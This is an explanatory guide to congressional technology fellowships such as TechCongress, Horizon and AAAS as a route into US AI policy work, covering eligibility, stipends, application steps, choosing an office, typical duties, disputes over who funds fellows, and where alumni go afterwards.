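# TechCongress and other congressional technology fellowships as a route into AI policy

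## What congressional technology fellowships are and how to enter one

A congressional technology fellowship is a paid post, usually lasting about a year, in which an engineer, scientist or other technologist works on the staff of a United States congressional office. The fellow follows the office's rules, but an outside body normally pays the stipend. The best-known programme is the Congressional Innovation Fellowship, which the non-profit TechCongress has run since 2016. The Horizon Fellowship, a newer programme for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, also sends people to Congress. The Science & Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which date from 1973, do the same. TechCongress and Horizon don't require government experience, so a person can go straight from a technical job into AI policy.

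### Who works in Congress

Staff on Capitol Hill ("the Hill", shorthand for Congress and the people who work there) mostly work in one of two kinds of office. Each of the 100 senators and 435 representatives has a personal office, whose staff serve that one member. They advise on votes, draft bills, answer letters from constituents and meet lobbyists. A representative's office has only a few policy staff, so each covers many subjects. For example, *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress's list of placements, lists space, cybersecurity, energy, financial services, trade and education among the subjects covered by Stephen Duraiswamy, a 2026 TechCongress fellow with Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee.

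A committee handles bills and investigations in one field, such as foreign affairs or the judiciary, and each party on it has its own staff. The majority staff work for the chair, who decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it takes up. The minority staff prepare the other party's members, who can question witnesses and propose amendments but do not control the agenda. Committee jobs tend to be narrower than jobs in a personal office. Alexander Koch, another 2026 fellow, works on export controls and semiconductors for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Of the 15 fellows on the 2026 list, ten went to personal offices and five to committees.

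### Why Congress borrows technical knowledge

Few of these staff have a technical background, and AI now affects most areas of policy. In *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the news outlet Transformer that the typical request from a congressional aide is "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Companies are ready to supply the missing knowledge, along with their own views. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a single year and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of that was for AI. These companies can also offer salaries and stock that Congress cannot match, so many of the people who understand AI best work for firms with a stake in the rules.

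In 1972 Congress created its own technical staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study complex technologies at the request of committee heads. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw the office, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. At the time, it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's dollars.

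The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since taken over part of that mission. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team, which studies new technologies for legislators and has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, estimates that a modern equivalent of the old office would cost about $100 million a year.

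Fellowships give a member of Congress an aide who understands the technology and is in the office when an amendment needs redrafting that afternoon. Support agencies can send good reports, but they don't provide such an aide. Fellowships cost Congress little because outside funders pay for them, though this arrangement has drawn criticism.

### The growth of TechCongress

Travis Moore, a former legislative director (the aide who runs a member's policy work) to Representative Henry Waxman of California, founded TechCongress to place technologists on congressional staffs. The first two fellows started in 2016. For 2019 the programme chose eight, then its largest class, as i360Gov reported in *New TechCongress fellows come from industry, defense and government tech roles*. By June 2025 the total number of fellows had reached 123, including 14 that year, according to TechCongress. A year later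 Aleena Khan, who manages its programmes and outreach, put the total at nearly 140 in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*.

TechCongress takes few fellows each year and does not always reach its target. It aimed to recruit 20 for 2026. At one point it reopened applications for that class on a rolling basis without advertising them widely, according to *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. It then reported that 16 fellows had arrived in January, and its April placement list had 15 names. The shortfall might reflect money, withdrawals or a lack of suitable candidates. Places can come up after the official deadline, so the TechCongress newsletter is worth reading in the autumn.

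TechCongress also says that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but it gives that claim alongside a count of 95 fellows, which is years out of date, and the April list does not account for the sixteenth person. The record is still very good, since 123 earlier fellows plus 15 makes 138, which fits Khan's "nearly 140".

### The two TechCongress tracks

An applicant's track depends on their years of experience. The Congressional Innovation Fellowship takes early-career people with two to six years of experience after a first degree, and the Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship takes people with eight or more. Applicants with exactly seven years select both tracks on the form, and the selection team chooses the track and sets the stipend to match.

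TechCongress counts graduate study and full-time military service as experience, but not internships, according to *Application & Fellowship Resources*. A person who goes straight from a bachelor's degree into a five-year doctorate finishes with five years of experience and belongs on the early-career track. After three years of work, the same person has eight and can apply as a senior fellow, which pays $22,600 more a year. New graduates with a bachelor's degree and no work experience cannot apply.

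Applicants need professional experience of building or analysing technology, or of putting technology policy into practice, and must be able to explain it to non-specialists. They do not need a computer science degree. Past fellows include journalists, geneticists and economists, according to Khan. For 2027 TechCongress also hoped for one or two fellows from three newer areas: climate and energy, government innovation (such as the online delivery of benefits), and the way government funds and conducts science. People who work on AI do not need to fit any of these areas, because the programme's ordinary technology remit covers AI.

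TechCongress accepts US citizens and people who have, or qualify for, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that shields some immigrants who came to the country as children from deportation. Fellows don't need a security clearance, though committees that handle classified material may hesitate to take someone without one. Fellows must live in Washington because the work includes assisting members of Congress at hearings and votes.

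Early-career fellows in the 2027 class serve from January to October and may extend by two weeks. Senior fellows serve from January to December and may add a month to write about the experience and look for a job. TechCongress (2026) advertises a senior stipend of $100,600 for 2027, up from the $96,750 that *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists for 2026.

The early-career figure needs more care, because it is an annual rate for a post that lasts less than a year. In 2026 the advertised stipend was $73,500, which TechCongress paid at $6,125 a month. Over the ten months from January to October a fellow received:

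10 × $6,125 = $61,250

That is $12,250 less than the advertised figure. TechCongress's *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists the 2027 rate as $78,000 a year, or $6,500 a month. At that rate, ten months come to $65,000, and the optional two weeks would add about $3,250.

On top of the stipend, fellows on both tracks can claim:

- up to $425 a month towards health insurance, which they can buy through the same exchange as members of Congress and their staff
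- up to $2,000 for moving to Washington, and up to $2,000 for the first month's accommodation
- up to $2,000 for travel, which many fellows spend on a visit to their member's home district or state
- up to $2,000 for courses, conferences and other professional development
- $500 for work clothes, and up to three sessions with a career coach.

Several of these are reimbursements, so a fellow needs some savings to cover the move before the money comes back.

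### From application to offer

TechCongress applicants write two essays, one on their qualifications and one on their motivations, and a memo on a technology policy question. They also submit a CV of up to two pages and the names of two referees, who do not have to write letters. TechCongress posts an offline copy of the form, so applicants can draft their answers months before the round opens.

The first review is anonymous to limit unconscious bias, so applicants remove their name, photograph and LinkedIn address from the CV and leave their name out of the file name. They may list publications if they black out their own name. Candidates who pass have a 20-minute interview, and those who do well have a second interview of 45 minutes. TechCongress then checks references, after telling the candidate, and makes offers. The process takes eight to ten weeks. Khan writes that candidates get a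 guide before each interview and learn how many people TechCongress is interviewing in that round. Unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback.

TechCongress selects fellows for technical ability, professional achievement, communication skills and potential for leadership in technology policy. It also considers how applicants would use the fellowship year in their own careers, which they can easily neglect to explain when writing about the importance of AI.

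In *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*, TechCongress called its 2025 round the most competitive so far. Applications for the 2027 round closed on 25 June 2026, and applications for January 2028 open in summer 2027.

### The Horizon Fellowship

Horizon covers a narrower range of subjects than TechCongress but places fellows in more kinds of institutions. It takes specialists in emerging technology and offers three tracks: Congress, the executive branch (the White House, federal departments and agencies) and think tanks. It planned for 35 fellows in 2026, about twice as many as TechCongress placed.

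The 2027 call, which Binghamton University posted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, describes three levels. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no doctorate. They serve six months and can be placed only at think tanks, not in Congress. Fellows typically have a doctorate or at least three years of relevant experience, and senior fellows have twelve years or more, including substantial leadership. Both groups serve twelve-month terms, which Horizon may renew.

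Horizon pays $78,000 a year at the junior level, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. A six-month junior term therefore pays $39,000. Each fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving. Horizon would normally class people who have just finished a doctorate as full fellows and pay them about $10,800 a month, whereas TechCongress would put most of them on its early-career track at $6,500 a month.

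Horizon's timetable is also less risky for fellows than TechCongress's. Horizon fellows begin with ten weeks of part-time remote training, which runs from January to March for the 2027 class. They spend April and May finding a host organisation and usually start work in the summer, so they can keep their current job until they have an offer. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100%. TechCongress fellows move to Washington in January and begin interviewing with offices only after three weeks of orientation, though they receive the stipend in the meantime.

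Horizon requires permission to work in the United States but not citizenship. Non-citizens are easiest to match with think tanks. Executive branch offices hesitate to take them, partly because non-citizens have difficulty getting a security clearance, and some congressional offices prefer citizens even though they can legally accept permanent residents.

Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. The deadline for the 2027 class was 30 August 2026.

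### The AAAS fellowships

AAAS, the scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, runs by far the largest of the three programmes, but most of its fellows do not go to Congress. Of the 148 in the 2025–26 class, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Six of the 38 belonged to a cohort of AI experts. Applicants have been able to choose this cohort, the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, on the main form since the round that opened in September 2025, as Vanderbilt School of Medicine noted in *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Another pilot, Pathways to Policy, sends scientists to non-profits, companies and think tanks.

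Applicants to the AAAS fellowship need US citizenship and either a doctorate or a master's degree in engineering plus three years of professional experience, according to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program*. A law degree does not count as a doctorate, and federal employees cannot apply. The fellowship year runs from September to August, and applications are due on 1 November.

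Pay depends on the sponsor. *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, a listing in the grant directory Grantable, gives a range of $101,401 to $131,826 for the AAAS programme. Scientific societies also sponsor congressional fellows within that programme and set their own terms. The American Institute of Physics offers $91,000 to two scientists a year and accepts permanent residents as well as citizens, according to *AIP Science Policy Fellowship; Congressional Placement*. Applicants need a doctorate in physics or a closely related field, membership of one of the institute's member societies and three letters of recommendation.

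| Programme | Who may apply | Where fellows serve | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, early-career | US citizens and people eligible for DACA, with 2–6 years' experience including graduate study | Congress | 10 months from January | $78,000 annual rate ($65,000 over ten months) |
| TechCongress, senior | The same, with 8 or more years | Congress | 12 months from January | $100,600 |
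| Horizon | People with permission to work in the US, at three levels of experience | Congress, executive branch or think tanks; junior fellows in think tanks only | 6 months (junior) or 12 months, with possible renewal | Annual rates of $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000 and up, plus $17,000 for benefits |
| AAAS | US citizens with a doctorate, or an engineering master's and three years' work | Mostly the executive branch; about a quarter in Congress | 12 months from September | About $101,000–$132,000; less from some partner societies |

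### Which programme suits whom

TechCongress is the natural choice for a software engineer or security specialist without a doctorate who wants to work only in Congress. All of its placements and its entire orientation are there. It also suits people whose technical work lies outside the emerging technologies that Horizon covers, and it is the only one of the three that explicitly invites DACA recipients.

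Horizon is probably the first fellowship to consider for an AI specialist with three or more years' experience. It pays much better, fellows train before they have to resign from their jobs, and candidates undecided between Congress, an agency and a think tank can apply to the track that appeals most. It is also the only option here for new bachelor's graduates, and the main one for permanent residents, except physicists who qualify for the American Institute of Physics place.

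The AAAS fellowship suits scientists with doctorates, especially those who would be happy to work in an agency. Researchers who specifically want to work in Congress can apply to the AI cohort or to a scientific society in their field.

The deadlines fall in June, August and November, so one person can apply to all three in a single year. The 2026 rounds had closed by December 2026, so someone starting then would apply from summer 2027 and, if accepted by TechCongress, begin work in January 2028.

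### Common mistakes in applications

TechCongress does not forbid the use of language models. Khan accepts them for brainstorming and editing, particularly on the policy memo, but says that reviewers notice when applicants use them to answer personal questions or write large parts of an essay. Khan gives no evidence of how reliably reviewers can tell. Even an undetected chatbot essay can hurt an application, because applicants who draw on the same models and the same TechCongress website will produce similar answers, and reviewers at the anonymous stage see only the CV, essays and memo. The motivations essay is the worst place to rely on a model, since a model has no access to the applicant's reasons for wanting to work in Congress.

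Many suitable people never apply. Khan finds that candidates rule themselves out because they have not worked in government. But many fellows arrive without that experience, and TechCongress considers the lack of it an advantage for some of them. Horizon also warns people against disqualifying themselves too quickly.

TechCongress describes the fellowship as policy work in which fellows deliver no products, so applicants who propose to spend the year building software have usually misunderstood the job. One exception is a 2026 fellow who is helping Senator Mark Warner's office develop AI tools for its own research and tracking. Offices mostly want advice on legislation, and applicants can use the memo to show they can give it, by making a clear recommendation that a busy aide without technical training could follow.

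The remaining errors are clerical. Applicants leave their name in the CV's file name, count internships as experience, or send the form with research papers that TechCongress says it has no time to read.

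## Choosing an office, doing the work, and the dispute over who pays

### Orientation and the search for an office

TechCongress fellows spend their first three weeks in training. In January 2026 the first week covered the structure of Congress, the subjects each committee handles and how a bill becomes law, according to TechCongress. In the second week fellows learned to write memos and letters and to plan a hearing, and they visited the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' research questions. Former fellows taught several sessions. Orientation also includes meetings with academics, civil society groups and technology companies.

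The 2026 orientation ended on 29 January with a reception on Capitol Hill, where fellows met staff from offices interested in hosting a fellow. Fellows then interview with offices. TechCongress arranges meetings with offices that have already shown interest and uses its contacts to reach others, but fellows do most of the searching and decide where to work.

TechCongress allows three weeks for choosing an office, but in 2026 the process ran through February and March. A slow search hurts early-career fellows the most, because their term ends in October. Choosing an office at the end of March instead of mid-February leaves them seven months there instead of about eight and a half. Fellows can save some of that time by arriving in January with a list of target members and their committees.

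### Which office to choose

A fellow choosing an office can reasonably start with three rules of thumb from *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Other things being equal, a job in the Senate offers more influence than one in the House, committee staff have more than the staff of a single member, and majority staff have more than minority staff. Senators serve longer terms, have larger and more specialised staffs, and can stall a bill alone. Committees rewrite bills and decide whether they go forward, and the majority controls the committee chairs. 80,000 Hours bases these rules on how Congress works and offers no data on what staff achieved in each kind of office. It also warns that one influential member can have more influence than an entire committee.

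Fellows rarely get an office that satisfies all three. The TechCongress fellows who joined personal offices in 2026 split evenly between senators and representatives, and all those who joined committees joined House committees. A fellow may well have to choose between a senator's office and a House committee, and the rules don't settle that choice.

These three tests can also mislead. Representative Lori Trahan's office failed all of them in 2026 because it was a personal office, in the House, and held by a Democrat in the minority. Yet in June, Transformer reported, she and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced models. Choosing an office that works on AI does not guarantee that a fellow will work on it, since Trahan's TechCongress fellow that year was listed as working on privacy.

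The member's committee seats are a better guide to choosing a personal office. David Shorr's evaluation of the programme's first three classes, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), found that seven of ten decisions to host a fellow stemmed from the office's committee assignments. A fellow whose member sits on the right committee can prepare questions for its hearings and amendments to its bills without joining the committee's staff.

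The majority and minority labels on the 2026 list will also be out of date for 2027 and 2028 applicants. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), so the majority and minority staffs swap places in January 2027. The Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which hosted a fellow as the majority, will lose control of its committee's agenda, while the Democratic staffs of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, which each hosted one as the minority, will gain control of theirs. Zoe Lofgren is in line to lead the House science committee, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026). *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who hosted a 2026 fellow, becomes majority whip,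 the senator who rounds up the party's votes.

President Trump can still veto bills, so for the next two years a post with the majority will probably offer more chances to work on hearings and investigations than on new laws. A fellow who wants to work on a bill that passes would do better with a member who works with the other party.

Some offices let junior staff draft bills and lead meetings, while others are rigidly hierarchical. 80,000 Hours recommends asking current or former staff which kind an office is. People who work in Congress nearly always pick one party and rarely switch, so a fellow who hopes to stay should be comfortable with the host's party.

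### AI work in the 2026 class

Nine of the 15 portfolios that TechCongress listed for 2026 mention AI, and none covers only AI. Alexander Koch's export-control post at House Foreign Affairs is among the most specialised, though its description does not mention AI. Export controls limit what American firms may sell abroad, and the Commerce Department uses them to restrict sales of advanced AI chips. Koch's committee oversees that work and drafts changes to export-control law.

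Elizabeth Merrigan, in Schatz's office, covers AI governance, online safety, data privacy and Senate modernisation. Kent Keil advises Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, on AI, data, quantum technology and workforce policy. Yalini Prabhakaran, on the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee, works on AI, intellectual property, antitrust and surveillance.

Few fellows' contributions are easy to trace. TechCongress credits one fellow with helping to organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, but does not say what the fellow did.

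B Cavello spent the 2021 fellowship with Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and supported the office's work on algorithmic accountability, the effort to make companies answer for decisions their software makes. Wyden had introduced a bill on the subject in 2019. In February 2022 Wyden, Senator Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a rewritten Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would have required companies to assess the effects of automated systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, and to report to the Federal Trade Commission. Wyden introduced it again in 2023, but it did not become law. Cavello's fellowship contributed to the bill, though outsiders cannot tell which parts were Cavello's and which came from permanent staff. In 2026 Cavello taught the subject to new fellows as a case study.

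### What fellows spend their time on

Most fellows spend little of the year writing bills. Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staff (four Democrats and three Republicans) who had supervised them. Only two of the fellows said they had worked on bills. Seven had worked on letters to federal agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings and five had taken part in meetings with visitors to the office. Three had organised or attended roundtables, and three had written internal memos or reports.

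Fellows can quickly learn to write letters, and a letter from a member of Congress can embarrass an agency or company into acting. One fellow was less impressed by letters and thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate. Fellows and supervisors agreed more about meetings. Lobbyists visit some committee offices almost constantly, and a fellow with technical training can tell when a claim about a product is false.

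Fellows can become useful quickly. One noticed in their first month that an agency had missed a legal requirement to update its privacy protections. Another took over a colleague's work when the colleague left two months into the fellowship.

The counts come from only ten people, and they probably understate work on bills, because Shorr interviewed five of the ten in the third month of their fellowships. The descriptions of daily work are more reliable than Shorr's praise for the programme. Fellows had little reason to exaggerate how many letters they wrote, but TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, helped set the questions, and Shorr writes that the project did not probe for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would. Shorr put suggested corrections in a separate, confidential report.

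TechCongress tells applicants that passing a law during the fellowship is rare. It judges success more by what fellows learn and whether they know what they want to do next. That is a fair standard for a career programme, but a fellow could meet it without helping the office much.

### How a year goes wrong

Some fellows land in dysfunctional offices. One told Shorr that colleagues were "climbing over each other" to do something the boss would get credit for. An applicant won't learn this from an office's website, so it is worth asking what happened to the office's last fellow. The fellows Shorr interviewed also wanted TechCongress to give blunter advice on placements.

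Other fellows arrive with a grand proposal, or expect to talk to the senator every day. A supervisor advised them to spend the first weeks learning what is practical in that office. One scientist at first thought colleagues who talked all day were only pretending to work, but later realised they were gathering competing views before advising someone with the power to decide. Fellows with good technical ideas can also forget to ask whether anyone in the member's state or district will notice the result.

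Fellows also get into trouble by advising outside their expertise. Congressional staff may expect a technologist to understand all technology, and a machine-learning engineer could easily be asked about encryption or broadband. One of Shorr's interviewees became more careful about less familiar subjects after disagreeing with two other fellows, one current and one former, about an issue in the interviewee's own field. Fellows who don't know an answer do better to say so and ask another fellow, which TechCongress makes easy through an active Slack group.

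### The dispute over who pays

Critics of the fellowships worry more about the funders than about individual fellows. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of Horizon fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

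Some critics objected to the funder's ideas. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared its influence would distract Congress from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. Raji also thought licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network supported, would protect the leading companies from competition.

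Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that conflicts of interest should bar fellows from working on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or drafting laws that could benefit its backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon was by then independent of Open Philanthropy but did not say how much of its money still came from it. Open Philanthropy denied playing an active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

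Politico's best evidence against these replies was an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the document is better evidence that the early programme attracted people with similar concerns than that it applied an ideological test.

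The conflict was more direct in a second programme. In December 2023, Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* on six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the group's funding and would have to obey the laws its fellows might help write. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner and helped raise the money. AAAS launched it in about two months.

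AAAS said the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where they worked. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had stayed out of selection and placement. Stretton was unconvinced and asked how people would feel if large banks paid staff on the Banking Committee. One of the six fellows worked for the Senate Banking Committee, though the funders were technology companies.

TechCongress has gone further to separate itself from industry. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, provided its first money, but Moore told Bordelon that it had since dropped those ties and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. According to its *About Us*, TechCongress takes no money from companies, limits any one funder to 25% of the budget and gives funders no say over selection, training or placement. TechCongress' listing on a job board puts the limit at 20%, so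 applicants may want to ask which applies. The limit is also hard for outsiders to check. Knight gave $2.25 million in 2022, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021). If TechCongress counted all of that in one year, it would need a budget of at least $9 million to stay within 25%, so it probably spread the grant over several years.

TechCongress also says it serves both parties equally. Its 2026 list is close to balanced, with eight fellows working with Democrats, six with Republicans, and one at the House Appropriations Committee with no party given.

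TechCongress's concern for independence affects AI applicants. Moore told Bordelon that wanting to work only on AI is a "red flag". People who care mainly about AI should therefore show that they could be useful on other subjects, which they will probably have to cover anyway.

The argument has continued since 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The act would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security hawks want the same controls for their own reasons, so Banks could easily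 have introduced the bill without a fellow.

The Examiner also reported that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon replied that its many donors and its fellows span the political spectrum and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. It had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats.

Ending the fellowships would not end industry's access to Congress. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin that year to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google and Nvidia. The companies were pressing Congress to override state AI laws, and some of the aides worked for members with leading roles on AI.

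Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the private sector when it "can just hire it itself". He had earlier complained to Bordelon that most fellows leave within a year or two, taking their knowledge with them.

Some members want more expertise inside Congress. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that legislators from both parties introduced a bill in November 2026 to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

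### The law and the ethics rules

Politico and the Washington Examiner both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets non-profits pay fellows in Congress and the executive branch, but it fits the executive branch better. The Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profits, which can keep paying them. Its definition of a federal agency, in section 3371 of title 5 of the US Code, includes executive agencies and a few congressional bodies such as the Library of Congress, but does not name the offices of senators and representatives. The House and Senate have their own rules for fellows. Under the House Ethics Manual, a fellowship is a temporary educational post that an outside sponsor may pay for.

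Congressional fellows must follow the same ethics rules as other staff. These restrict gifts, ban fellows from soliciting them, and restrict payments for speeches, articles and appearances. TechCongress also requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest. The statement covers past and future work, board seats, consultancies and the financial interests of a partner or dependants. The government may also require a financial disclosure. An engineer who holds shares in an AI company, or whose partner does, should raise this with TechCongress before accepting a place.

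Fellows in agencies follow the rules for federal employees instead. TechCongress' 2024 AI Security Fellowship, which placed technologists in agencies, also required a federal background check before work began.

The TechCongress statement covers a fellow's own interests, but Stretton's complaint is about the funders' interests. Applicants and host offices have to ask about those themselves.

### What to ask about money

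An applicant should put these questions to the programme before accepting:

- Who paid for this year's class, and what share came from the largest funder?
- Does any funder own part of an AI company, or lobby on AI?
- Did any funder restrict its money to a particular subject, such as AI or biosecurity?
- Do funders see the names of candidates or host offices, or meet fellows during the year?

A host office should ask the same questions, and also ask the fellow about shares, past employers and any promise of a job to return to. If a funder or former employer has a direct stake in a bill, the office can have someone else draft it and still use the fellow to explain the technology. The office should also have a permanent staff member check the fellow's work, as Heinrich's office told Politico it did, and be ready to tell a reporter who pays the fellow.

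## Where fellows go afterwards

### How many stay in Congress

Kevin Kosar's complaint that most fellows soon leave fits TechCongress's own numbers. In December 2025 TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* counted 35 alumni who had become full-time congressional staff, out of 130 fellows placed:

35 ÷ 130 = 27%

Congressional offices hired five of the 14 fellows in the 2025 class (36%), compared with 30 of the 116 before them (26%). But the class was so small that if two of the five had gone elsewhere, the share would have been 21%.

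The 27% figure may be slightly too low, because its denominator of 130 looks too high. TechCongress reported 123 fellows in June 2025, including that year's class, and the next class did not arrive until January 2026. Dividing 35 by 123 gives 28%. The 15 fellows placed in 2026 don't belong in the calculation yet, since their year is only now ending.

People who want to stay probably have better odds than this, because the total includes fellows who never looked for a job in Congress.

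### Why the published figures don't match

According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, about a third of fellows stay in government, in either branch, a third go to civil society organisations or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs with more policy work than before.

Subtracting the 35 fellows behind the 27% from the first of those thirds probably gives the wrong number for the executive branch. A third of 130 is about 43, which would leave only eight people. But the 35 appears to include everyone who ever took a staff job in Congress, while the thirds may describe fellows' first jobs or their present ones. A fellow who spent two years on a representative's staff and then moved to a university would count among the 35, but might now be counted under civil society. The thirds may also be old, since they appear on the same page as the outdated count of 95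 fellows.

Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into "full-time roles in policy and government", according to the call for applications that Binghamton University posted. But policy roles can include think-tank jobs, and some Horizon fellows work at think tanks from the start. If TechCongress counted policy jobs that broadly, its figure would be at least two thirds, and close to 100% if it also counted policy jobs in industry. Horizon's higher figure is therefore no evidence that its fellows are more likely than TechCongress's to stay in government.

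The two programmes also attract different people. Horizon looks for people who want a career in public service, and a possible second term gives them longer to find a job. Some TechCongress fellows treat the year as an experiment. Horizon's pool of alumni is also small. It had placed just over 80 fellows before its 2026 class, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, and any still serving were not yet alumni.

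Programmes inside federal agencies can report even higher figures. The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year scheme that hires early-career technologists into agencies, reports that 95% of its first cohort chose to stay in government (*On USDC's third anniversary, Fellows from all three cohorts reflect*, 2024). Those fellows had already worked in the federal government for two years, and the figure predates the Trump administration's large cuts to the federal workforce in 2025.

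### Jobs on the Hill

TechCongress named the five people whom Congress hired from the 2025 class. Their fellowship placements come from TechCongress' *Alumni Spotlight*.

| Fellow | Host office in 2025 | Hired by | Subjects in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Sandagata | Senator Mike Rounds (Republican) | Senator Cynthia Lummis (Republican) | AI, technology, innovation, export controls, permits for data centres |
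| Dhruv Kathuria | Representative Jan Schakowsky (Democrat) | Same office | Labour and trade, manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications, emerging technologies |
| Ilona Bodnar | Senate Homeland Security Committee, minority staff | Same committee | AI, quantum and other emerging technologies, technology purchasing, cybersecurity |
| Joshua Chavez | Representative John McGuire (Republican) | Same office | Defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications, trade |
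| Rahul Hebbar | House Foreign Affairs Committee, majority staff | Same committee | Export controls on emerging technology, technical standards, internet freedom |

Four of the five stayed with the offices that had hosted them. Hebbar had a computer science degree and a master's in public policy, and had done research for the New York City Council. He worked on export controls as a fellow, and the committee then hired him to continue that work as a professional staff member, a common title for a committee's policy specialists. The committee also took on Alexander Koch to work on export controls in 2026, so it evidently had enough work for both.

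Sandagata, a data scientist who had studied public opinion for political campaigns, was the only one to change offices. He worked on AI and science policy for Rounds, then became a policy adviser to another Republican senator, Lummis. Her office had hosted another fellow from his class, Matt Burtell, who worked on AI and competition.

Rounds replaced Sandagata with another fellow, Kent Keil, in 2026. An office that can get a technologist free every year has less reason to pay for a permanent one. Fellows who hope to stay should ask at the interview whether the office has ever hired a fellow permanently and whether it expects to have money for the post.

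A permanent job can also mean less specialised work. Kathuria spent the fellowship on subjects such as data security, self-driving cars and AI in healthcare, but the staff job added labour and manufacturing. Congressional jobs are also not very secure. A personal office closes when its member leaves Congress, and a committee's minority staff is usually smaller than its majority staff. Republican committee aides in both chambers face that reduction in January 2027, while Democrats on the committees will be hiring.

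### Jobs in the executive branch

Victoria Houed went from TechCongress to a philanthropy and then to the executive branch. Before the fellowship, she had been a software engineer and product manager at Cards Against Humanity, a party-game company, and had helped lead a mayoral campaign's technology team. In 2020 she became a TechCongress fellow with Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and worked on internet access, privacy, antitrust and disinformation.

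Houed next worked at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. She funded science and technology policy projects there and taught people how to pitch ideas to Congress and the executive branch, according to the American Democracy Summit's *Victoria Houed*. By 2023 she was Director of AI Policy and Strategy at the Commerce Department and was also advising the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that works on modernising government. In 2025 TechCongress reported that she was working on a way for people to apply for government benefits by text message.

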